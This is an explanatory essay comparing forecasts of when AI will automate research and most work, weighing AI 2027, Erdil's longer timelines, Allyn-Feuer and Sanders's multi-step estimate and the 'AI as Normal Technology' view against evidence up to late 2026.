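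The evidence for faster doubling is fairly good. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* explains that models from 2024 onward fit a doubling time of about 3.5 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at four months per doubling that would shift a forecast by only about five months. Nobody has comparable evidence about how long a horizon an automated coder would need.

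### How the scenario compares with events

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026 they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to roughly 75 percent in July, and by August gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

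In the scenario, takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027, and at 75 percent, after 28 months, in August 2027. At 65 percent, the takeoff would also take longer, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower progress than this simple scaling implies, because they thought the supply of chips and researchers would grow more slowly in later years.

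The 65 percent average can hide a failure in the part of the scenario that matters most, AI's speedup of research. A critic writing for the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this speedup was only 17 percent of what AI 2027 had predicted for that date, and that the average came mostly from things like benchmark scores and data center construction. Part of the shortfall arose because AI 2027 had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began. One of its authors noted in reply that the leading laboratories' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast.

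Their other errors were mostly about politics and institutions. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one and making computing power a priority by mid-2026, which did not happen. It also gave OpenBrain security good enough to keep out major criminal hackers, a level the authors doubt OpenAI or Anthropic has reached. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The survey they chose to measure this showed no increase, although they think interest has clearly grown.

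### Extrapolating the coding speedup

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, brought the dates forward only slightly, but changed how they arrived at them. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. A speedup of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity that grows is the excess over 1. If *u* is the speedup today, *U* the speedup an automated coder would provide and *d* the doubling time of the excess, the wait is

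*t* = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated a current speedup of 2x, a required speedup of 20x, and a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1x. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table starts from August 2026 and changes one or two of these estimates at a time.

| Assumption | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
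| Speedup today is 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Speedup today is 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Speedup today is 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 10 months | 42 | March 2030 |
| Automated coder needs 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2x today, doubling every 10 months | 66 | February 2032 |

Halving today's excess delays the date by only five months, which is one doubling time, while doubling the doubling time doubles the whole wait. Exaggeration by programmers therefore changes the forecast fairly little, provided that they always exaggerate by the same proportion.

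The data on both points are poor. The 4x figure comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff. The 1.04x and 1.2x figures come from a METR study that probably understated the benefit, since developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that Anthropic's staff were already working at more than twice their former speed, based on evidence that they merged eight times as much code per day.

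Anthropic's surveys showed the speedup rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the model behind the later survey was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

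Extrapolating AI company revenue and METR's time horizons gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the full model was overconfident and lowered its 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 percent. In February, Kwa had built a simpler, eight-parameter model that predicted 99 percent automation of AI research around 2032.

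The August dates all assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without government restrictions or an agreement among companies to slow down. The forecasters now state this assumption explicitly, which they had previously left unclear. If such a slowdown is likely, the milestones would probably come later than the dates in the table, even if all its technical estimates are correct.

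### METR's report and the November forecast

The scenario's prediction that looked weakest in early 2026 looked much more accurate by November. In an 11-week investigation, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The estimate was based on benchmark scores and had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

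If METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Kokotajlo had given such a rapid acceleration only about a 4 percent chance. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over AI research entirely, had been about 2030. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expect one in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi reports the new forecasts and agrees with the direction of the change, but he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting.

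Outsiders can't check the crucial 80 percent estimate. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including most of the evidence METR found convincing.

Anthropic's acceleration also has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so their acceleration could be the same one-time gain arriving a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of this argument, since three of its four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. A one-time gain would leave Anthropic progressing at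 a steady, faster rate, while a feedback loop would make the rate keep rising. A year of scores after the change is too little to distinguish the two.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

A second set of data appeared later that month. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its average error is called the loss, or log-perplexity. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely options, and a loss of 0.76 to choosing among about 2.1.

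OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the losses of 13 models on a sample of the company's own code held out from their training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91. OpenAI's models began to solve important open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further major capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 and thinks AI could conceivably produce a rapid run of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027.

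*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one.

It is unclear how much of this supports the AI 2027 account. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power and less to automation, though AI helped design the newest models. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, similarly suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated human research to a much larger supply of chips. That would produce a burst of catch-up progress, which could end once the backlog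 ran out.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and its successor o3 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, a difference that came mostly from later training. Zvi adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of great progress. The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell faster but capability indexes did not speed up. METR's researchers suggested on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

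### Erdil's case for decades

Erdil published his case for longer timelines three weeks after *AI 2027*. His median estimate for automating all remote work was 20 years, which was still sooner than the survey medians for general AI. He gave about a 30 percent chance that all remote work would be automated within ten years.

Erdil began with Nvidia's revenue because no benchmark measured the ability to do remote work. If that revenue kept growing at its long-run exponential rate, it would reach $20 trillion a year, his threshold for full automation, in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown linearly, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take some 250 years. Erdil chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by 30 percent with every doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the eighth takes 12 years.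 The internet industry slowed more sharply. Its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

*AI 2027* forecasts no such slowdown because it expects AI to speed up its own development. Erdil doubted that software alone could do this. A researcher's job involves much more than coding and reasoning about results, so he expected it to be about as hard to automate as remote work in general. Research also needs real-world data and experiments, which use chips. A million virtual researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. Many improvements to AI software work only at large scale, so discovering them takes more computing power as well as more thought.

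Erdil called these arguments "not very strong". He gave a 10 percent chance that within a decade algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He considered a broader feedback loop more likely, in which AI automates much of the economy and the extra output pays for more chips, data and research. That could also be explosive, but it can't begin until AI has taken over much ordinary work.

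His remaining argument concerned the skills AI lacked in 2025, when models did poorly at long tasks that require acting independently, handling images as well as text, and keeping track of a lot of information. Erdil expected these skills to require a lot of computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but AI agents were less than ten times faster at the research tasks they performed. He concluded that replacing remote workers would initially take at least as much computing power as their brains use. If chips keep improving at current rates, spending $10 trillion a year on them would, in 20 years, buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

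The page *AI 2027*, on a wiki about the Astral Codex Ten blog, records the scenario's reply to the shortage of chips, which is that better researchers use the same chips more efficiently. About half of AI's progress since 2020 came from improved algorithms, so making algorithmic progress ten times faster would make overall progress five times faster even if the supply of chips stopped growing. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes the tenfold speedup, and Erdil objects that researchers cannot achieve it without more experiments.

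### Which of Erdil's premises events have tested

Anthropic's revenue has so far grown faster than Erdil's argument suggests. By April 2026 it had passed $10 billion and had been growing about tenfold a year. But Erdil extrapolated Nvidia's revenue, not Anthropic's, and even Lifland and colleagues expect Anthropic's growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year.

METR's report on Anthropic challenges Erdil's view more directly. He did not expect algorithmic progress to speed up substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. If AI has already caused most of a twofold acceleration, he was wrong about the order of events. METR also saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead, although Anthropic redacted that analysis as well, according to Zvi. But a twofold acceleration is far below the tenfold one Erdil considered unlikely, and Anthropic was adding chips throughout.

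One detail in the same report supports his view. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's measured progress had only doubled. A shortage of chips for experiments would produce such a gap. Exaggeration by staff could also explain some of it, and the best model was too new to have had its full effect.

An independent test by METR supports his view of research work more clearly. METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human participants spend roughly $2,500 in labor for each 1 percent improvement. With up to $10,000 per attempt, the best two models achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent and the others did worse, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. AI was cheaper than human researchers only on small budgets. The test didn't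 include Anthropic's newest internal models.

The skills that models lacked in 2025 have improved most on tasks where a computer can check the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on easily verified software tasks are about 20 times as long as on METR's standard tests. It estimates that time horizons on tasks picked at random inside AI companies are only half to a third as long as on METR's tests, with no sign that this gap is growing quickly. Naam finds a much larger gap in OpenAI's and Google's own figures. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that models complete reliably grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

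## An estimate that transformative AI by 2043 is less than 1 percent likely

Erdil's case rests mostly on computing power and missing skills. Two years earlier, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) listed many more obstacles, from the need for cheap robots to a possible war over Taiwan, and put the chance of getting past all of them by 2043 at 0.4 percent. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders, who had a doctorate in applied physics and had advised semiconductor companies, was a research engineer at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity.

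Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper for the contest that Schukraft and Favaloro announced. They used the contest's definition of AGI, which includes physical tasks and sets a limit of roughly human cost, and took this to mean AI that does most human work for under $25 an hour. AI that is smarter than people but expensive would not count, nor would cheap AI with large gaps in its abilities.

This "transformative AGI" is a much higher bar than transformative AI in the usual sense. Sanders said he and his coauthor would have given better odds to AI as smart as people, or to AI that more than doubled world output. An economy that AI had doubled would look transformed to most people, so the 0.4 percent estimate is compatible with large changes by 2043. The two expected stunning progress over those 20 years and put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41 percent.

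### The ten steps

Each probability in the table assumes that all the steps above it have succeeded. The last column multiplies them as it goes down.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running cost falls below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
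| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic does not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The first five steps concern what people have to invent and build. The other five are events that could push the result past 2043, and on their own they limit it severely:

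0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.377.

If engineers were certain to solve every technical problem in time, and these five numbers were right, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 would be at most 38 percent.

A derailment here means a delay long enough to push AGI past 2043. If China invaded Taiwan, for example, Nvidia would lose its main manufacturer, TSMC, and would have to bid for space in Samsung's factories, adapt its designs to them and wait for new plants. Sanders expected this to cause a delay of a few years, which would matter much more if AGI was otherwise due in 2041 than if it was due in 2033.

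### Whether multiplying ten probabilities is fair

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. The steps have to average about 79 percent each for the result to reach 10 percent, and 93 percent for it to reach 50 percent. Few forecasters would give ten answers that high about events up to 20 years away.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each about even odds and arrived at 2 percent. By late March 2016, prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75 percent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that this implied roughly an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 percent chance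 of getting through the convention. Both numbers might have sounded overconfident, but a forecaster who refuses to use numbers that high can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

*The multiple stage fallacy* explains that a forecaster has to judge each later stage in a world where every earlier one succeeded. The mistake comes partly from failing to imagine that world, and even people who know this tend not to revise their beliefs far enough. For example, if Trump kept winning until March, he would be a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August.

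People also have a well-known bias in the other direction. Farnam Street quotes Daniel Kahneman's 1974 account of studies in which people overestimated the chance of a whole series of events because they started from the odds of a single one and adjusted too little. Ten steps at 80 percent each multiply to only 11 percent. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman objects that Yudkowsky had only two examples, and that businesses routinely multiply the share of customers who complete each stage of a purchase, with fairly good results. But those businesses can count customers at every stage, and nobody has data like that for AGI.

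Several critics said the steps are correlated, since cheaper AI would attract the money to build more chip factories. Sanders agreed that the correlations are massive but replied that the conditional probabilities already include them. In principle this fully answers the objection, because the chance of two events both happening is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, however closely they are linked. He said his forecast for chip production would be much lower than 46 percent if he were not assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

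Some of the later numbers still look like estimates for today's world. The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that the war estimate depends heavily on Taiwan, which would matter less if chip production had already grown enormously. Sanders called this a great criticism and said they may have focused too much on where factories are now. They put the chance of a depression at about 0.5 percent a year, or 10 percent over 20 years, and assumed that about half of depressions would derail AGI. Another critic thought it more likely that one in ten would, because investors would want to keep funding a technology close to automating all work, even in a slump.

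### Routes that the list leaves out

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, thought the list left out the most likely route, in which AI learns to do research and development before it masters physical jobs. It could then use that skill to design better chips, robots and algorithms, so success at one step would bring about the rest.

Sanders doubted that this would speed things up enough. OpenAI then had about 400 employees, and automating half their work would let them do the work of 800, but he did not consider that path-breaking. He argued that brainpower cannot be the main constraint, because AI companies choose not to hire the millions of clever people who work outside AI research. Experiments also need chips. The figures from 2026 are in the range he discussed. Lifland and colleagues, for example, cite a private estimate by the researcher Ryan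 Greenblatt that AI multiplies the labor going into AI research by 1.7. The disagreement is about whether a gain of that size keeps growing.

Ngo proposed a more symmetrical calculation. Let *p* be the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 if nothing extreme happens, *d* the chance that some disaster derails it, and *r* the chance that some equally extreme surprise puts a failing effort back on schedule. Then

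*P* = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*r*.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders in effect set *r* to zero. With their other numbers, *p* is 1.06 percent and *d* is 62 percent. The result rises from 0.4 percent to 1.4 percent if *r* is 1 percent, and to 5.3 percent if *r* is 5 percent. Almost all of the result then comes from *r*, and the ten careful estimates hardly affect it. Sanders accepted that including such surprises would produce much higher numbers and said that including them would be very reasonable.

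Adding routes can also inflate an estimate. Ten independent routes with a 10 percent chance each would give a 65 percent chance that at least one works. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes this point, and adds that people usually call a case "disjunctive" (meaning that any one of several routes would be enough) without estimating the probability of each route. Christiano's objection is stronger because he described one route and explained how it would work.

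### What other inputs give

The authors invited readers to substitute their own probabilities and predicted that most would struggle to get above 10 percent. The table changes the probabilities for only some of the steps.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Running cost 36% | 0.9% |
| Running cost 90% | 2.2% |
| Running cost 90%, algorithms 95% | 3.6% |
| Running cost 90%, algorithms 95%, learning 80% | 7.1% |
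| The same, with regulation and war at 90% each | 11.8% |
| All five technical steps certain | 38% |
| No derailment possible | 1.1% |

The second row applies Sanders's concession that a lower estimate of the brain's computing power could add 10 to 20 percentage points to the running-cost step. That change alone leaves the total below 1 percent. A reader who is very optimistic about software gets to about 7 percent, because the original probabilities for robots and chips still cut the result by nearly three quarters. The "less than 1 percent" figure is therefore sensitive to its inputs, but getting above 50 percent with this method requires confidence about almost every step, including the political ones.

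### Algorithms and learning

The estimate's first step requires algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with a realistic amount of time and computing power. Critics disliked treating this step separately from running cost, because a better algorithm needs fewer chips and more chips can make up for a worse algorithm. Separating them could count the same difficulty twice.

Since 2023, AI has learned to finish software tasks that take professionals a day, and an estimate of 60 percent for 2043 now looks low for mental work. But the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still completed only about one in six freelance projects to a professional standard, and physical skills are further behind. The step has not yet been achieved for the full range of tasks in the definition.

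The second step concerns how quickly AI can learn a job once suitable algorithms exist. AlphaGo Zero, a program by DeepMind, went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to superhuman play in three days. Sanders explained that this kind of training works when a computer can simulate the situation accurately and easily work out whether the result was good. Driving meets neither condition well. Simulated roads differ from real ones, so companies send fleets of cars out for millions of miles and pay people to supervise them. Engineers need feedback on one version of the system before they can train the next, and more chips do not shorten that wait. If the algorithms arrived only in 2038, there would be little time before 2043 to train AI to teach children to swim or to run a company.

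Christiano replied that thousands of copies of an AI can practice at once and pool what they learn. Existing methods seemed to need about 10,000 sequential rounds of practice, which would take little more than a year for an hour-long task. He also saw no reason why learning physical skills should take longer than the roughly ten years people need.

Sanders's two conditions describe the AI of 2026 well. Models have improved enormously at writing proofs and programs, which a computer can check in Lean or by running tests. They have improved much less at designing a useful evaluation or managing a café, where results come slowly and someone has to judge them. AI has met this step for work that a computer can check, but the question is not yet settled for most other work.

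### Running costs

The running-cost step has the lowest probability, and most of the disagreement about it comes from the estimate of the brain's computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put that power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, or about a million operations each time a signal crosses a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. They allowed for AGI needing anything from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ operations a second.

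The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At an illustrative rent of $2.50 an hour per chip, $25 an hour rents ten, which together perform 10¹⁶ operations a second. Matching the brain at that price would require 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computing per dollar. If computing prices fell by 30 percent a year, the average that Wiblin reports for the past decade, this would take 26 to 32 years, too long to meet the 2043 date. The step could succeed in time only if chips improved faster or if AGI needed far less computing than the brain. The 16 percent estimate depends heavily on the chance that AGI needs less than a thousandth of the brain's computing.

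Christiano thought experience had already shown the brain estimate to be much too high. He said it implied that GPT-3 should have behaved like a brain with about 1,000 neurons, fewer than many insects have. Sanders rejected that interpretation because AI had clearly surpassed people at some tasks and he expected only the first AGI systems to be inefficient.

Driving is one test of the estimate. If driving uses about 1 percent of the brain, the same reasoning implies that it takes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations a second. Sanders, who worked through this example, widened the range to 10¹⁴ to 10²³. Self-driving cars were beginning to work with about 10¹⁴, the bottom of that range. He did not find this too shocking, because the cars had taken more than a decade to get there and still learned far less efficiently than people. But the central estimate was too high by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. If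 the estimate for AGI is too high by the same factor, AGI would need about 10¹⁶ operations a second, which already cost $25 an hour in 2023.

Prices support the lower figures, at least for work that AI can already do. In November 2025 Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) for the output of its new model Claude Opus 4.5. A model writing 60 tokens a second continuously would produce 216,000 in an hour, costing $5.40. Users also pay for the text an agent reads, often many times over, and may run several copies at once, so a difficult task can cost much more. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, AI was cheaper than human researchers only on small budgets.

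AI has already met the $25 limit for many mental tasks. But nobody can price a system that does every job, because none exists, and the first one might use far more computing than current models.

### Robots

Sanders argued that even a human-level AI could not have done most human jobs with the robots of 2023. Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades, use little energy and have very good senses. He also pointed out that many people around the world would gladly steer a robot remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly any firm pays them to do it. If robots are not worth using even when human minds control them, the problem must be largely with the robots' hardware.

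In October 2025, 1X started taking orders for something close to this, a $20,000 humanoid home robot called NEO. The company planned to have staff guide it remotely through chores it could not yet do alone. Spread over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, the purchase price comes to $3.33 an hour. If the robot lasts that long and works at a useful speed, price is no longer the main obstacle. But NEO still needs a human operator for unfamiliar chores, so it is far from being able to wire a house.

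Driverless taxis are the most developed robots that work among the public. In 2018 Sanders gave a 90 percent chance that self-driving cars would not be on sale to individuals by 2025, but expected driverless taxis to arrive years earlier and spread slowly from city to city. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has followed roughly that path. Automating this one job took well over a decade, even though the vehicle already existed, and a general-purpose robot has to learn thousands of jobs.

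Forecasters remain cautious about the next few years. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a 39 percent chance to a slow scenario in which robots can unload dishwashers in only some homes by 2030. The robotics step is still unresolved, and faster progress in software has not yet changed that.

### Chips and power

An AI that can do every job would not do most human work unless there were enough copies of it, so the estimate includes mass production of chips and electricity as a required step. Critics replied that the contest question was only whether AI could learn nearly all tasks affordably, so this step might not be necessary. It still matters for the economy, because a few thousand virtual workers would barely affect output.

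The construction that the authors thought would need a strong push from AI is under way. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centers would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about double the 485 they used in 2025, with AI facilities accounting for roughly three quarters of the increase. It also said that delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the assembly of finished chips into working units) are slowing growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can support, and companies will not build all of them.

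Three quarters of the increase is about 386 terawatt-hours a year, or 44 gigawatts of continuous power. That is enough for roughly 30 million chips like the H100, if each draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment. At one chip per virtual worker, that could support 30 million virtual workers, compared with more than three billion human workers. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of the brain's computing power is right, each virtual worker would need 100,000 to a million chips, and the same power would support between 30 and 300 workers.

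Newer chips do more computing per unit of electricity, which would raise both totals, while training new models uses some of the power. Neither adjustment comes close to closing the gap. Whether the world is building enough chips therefore depends mainly on how much computing a virtual worker needs, and nobody can judge this step until that is clearer. The 13 years between the agency's 2030 projection and the 2043 deadline are also long enough to build many power stations and transmission lines.

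### Regulation, war and other delays

The authors thought regulation would become more likely as AI came closer to replacing workers, and gave it a 30 percent chance of preventing transformative AI by 2043. Ngo objected that strict rules would also have slowed research and chip production, so if both have succeeded, the rules were probably not very strict.

So far, regulation has not stopped companies from building more capable models. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. They require companies to document their models and, for the most powerful ones, to assess serious risks, but they do not limit how capable a model may be. In the United States, President Trump revoked the previous administration's main executive order on AI in January 2025. But no government has had to decide whether AI may replace most of its nurses, teachers and electricians,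 so events since 2023 are a poor guide to what governments would do if faced with that choice.

The authors also expected the race toward AGI to make war and engineered pandemics more likely, and natural pandemics less likely. By December 2026, three and a half of the 20 years had passed without an invasion of Taiwan, a new pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 or a depression. If the risks they estimated were spread evenly over the period, the chance of avoiding all three until the end of 2043 would have risen only from 60 percent to about 65 percent.

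## AI as normal technology, the argument that change takes decades

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mostly listed obstacles to building capable AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the longest delays to come later, while people work out how to use it. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) appeared two weeks after *AI 2027* and became the best-known case for slow change. They think economic effects would take decades even if AI research became arbitrarily fast.

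Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They expect AI eventually to automate most cognitive tasks, as machines took over most physical ones, but they argue that this will take decades and that people can keep control of how AI is used. Their view is also partly a recommendation, because they think people should keep that control. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that the argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it.

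Several critics object to the word "normal". *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* points to an interview in which Narayanan describes a future where chief executives leave most big decisions to AI, which does not sound normal. Watters (2026) also objects to the word in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education. *AI is Not Normal Technology* warns that AI may be very different from normal technology, and suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, but they wanted to contrast their view with the idea of AI as a new species.

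### From new methods to changed institutions

The argument starts from a standard theory of how innovations spread. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, divides the process into four stages, each with its own measure.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
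| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Unreliable results |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys of use | Learning time, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic statistics | Reorganization, laws, norms |

The first stage can progress very fast while little changes at the fourth. The stages also depend on each other, because developers need real users to find out where a product fails. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how this causes delays, since developers have to wait for data from users and people may not want to be test subjects. Much of what a company knows is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm. Privacy rules limit how much firms can share.

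*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took decades. It concludes that the delay comes from how much data current AI needs. Future AI could need less, which would shorten the process considerably. But even an AI that learns very quickly would have to get into the firm, see its files and watch how its people work, as a new employee does.

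### Hospitals, courts and other high-stakes settings

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes could do serious harm. In earlier research they looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Epic, a medical software company, made a more complex tool for predicting sepsis. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool had partly learned to detect diagnoses that doctors had already made.

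The AI Futures Project thinks these examples reflect the 2010s, when a hospital had to buy and install each system. Doctors can now open a chatbot themselves. The project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. In its view, the pace of adoption depends mostly on the boldest users and little on the most cautious institutions.

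Narayanan and Kapoor cite much lower figures for medicine. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12 percent of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent in 2023. Most doctors said they used AI in some way, but that included routine tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The gap between 12 and 76 percent is so large that it must come from different questions or different samples, so neither number is a conclusive measure of how much doctors rely on AI. Both sides agree that doctors mostly use AI to check or assist their own decisions rather than to make decisions for them.

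### Benchmarks and reliability

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, which lawyers in the United States must pass to practice. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. But preparing a legal filing takes judgment about strategy, and good lawyers can disagree about which strategy is best. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in every profession, the tasks that are easiest to score tend to be the least like the work that matters most.

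Their research group has since tried to measure one of the missing qualities, reliability. Narayanan (2026) argues that the key difference is between accuracy and reliability in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July. Benchmarks give the same 70 percent accuracy score to an agent that always succeeds on the same 70 percent of tasks and to one that fails unpredictably on any task three times in ten.

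Suppose a task takes a person an hour, checking the AI's answer takes 20 minutes, and both agents fail on 30 percent of tasks. With the predictable agent, people know which tasks it will fail and do those themselves, which takes an average of 18 minutes per task across all tasks. With the unpredictable agent, they have to check every answer and redo the failures, which takes an average of 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 minutes. The first agent saves 70 percent of the work and the second saves 37 percent.

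Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can be general-purpose, work without supervision, or handle high-stakes tasks, but not all three at once. The models he tested are older than the best ones of December 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

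### Supervising machines as a job

As AI takes over more tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their time telling it what to do and checking what it does. Factory work has already changed this way. Most factory workers once made things by hand, and many now program machines, watch assembly lines and deal with breakdowns. Narayanan compares the office worker of the future to a crane operator, who directs a machine that does the lifting.

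"AI as Normal Technology" favors supervising AI through audits, automatic monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and actions that people can undo. It predicts that market pressure will encourage these controls, because badly supervised AI makes expensive mistakes. It argues against having a person approve every action, because that would lose most of the benefit of automation and tired reviewers would end up approving everything.

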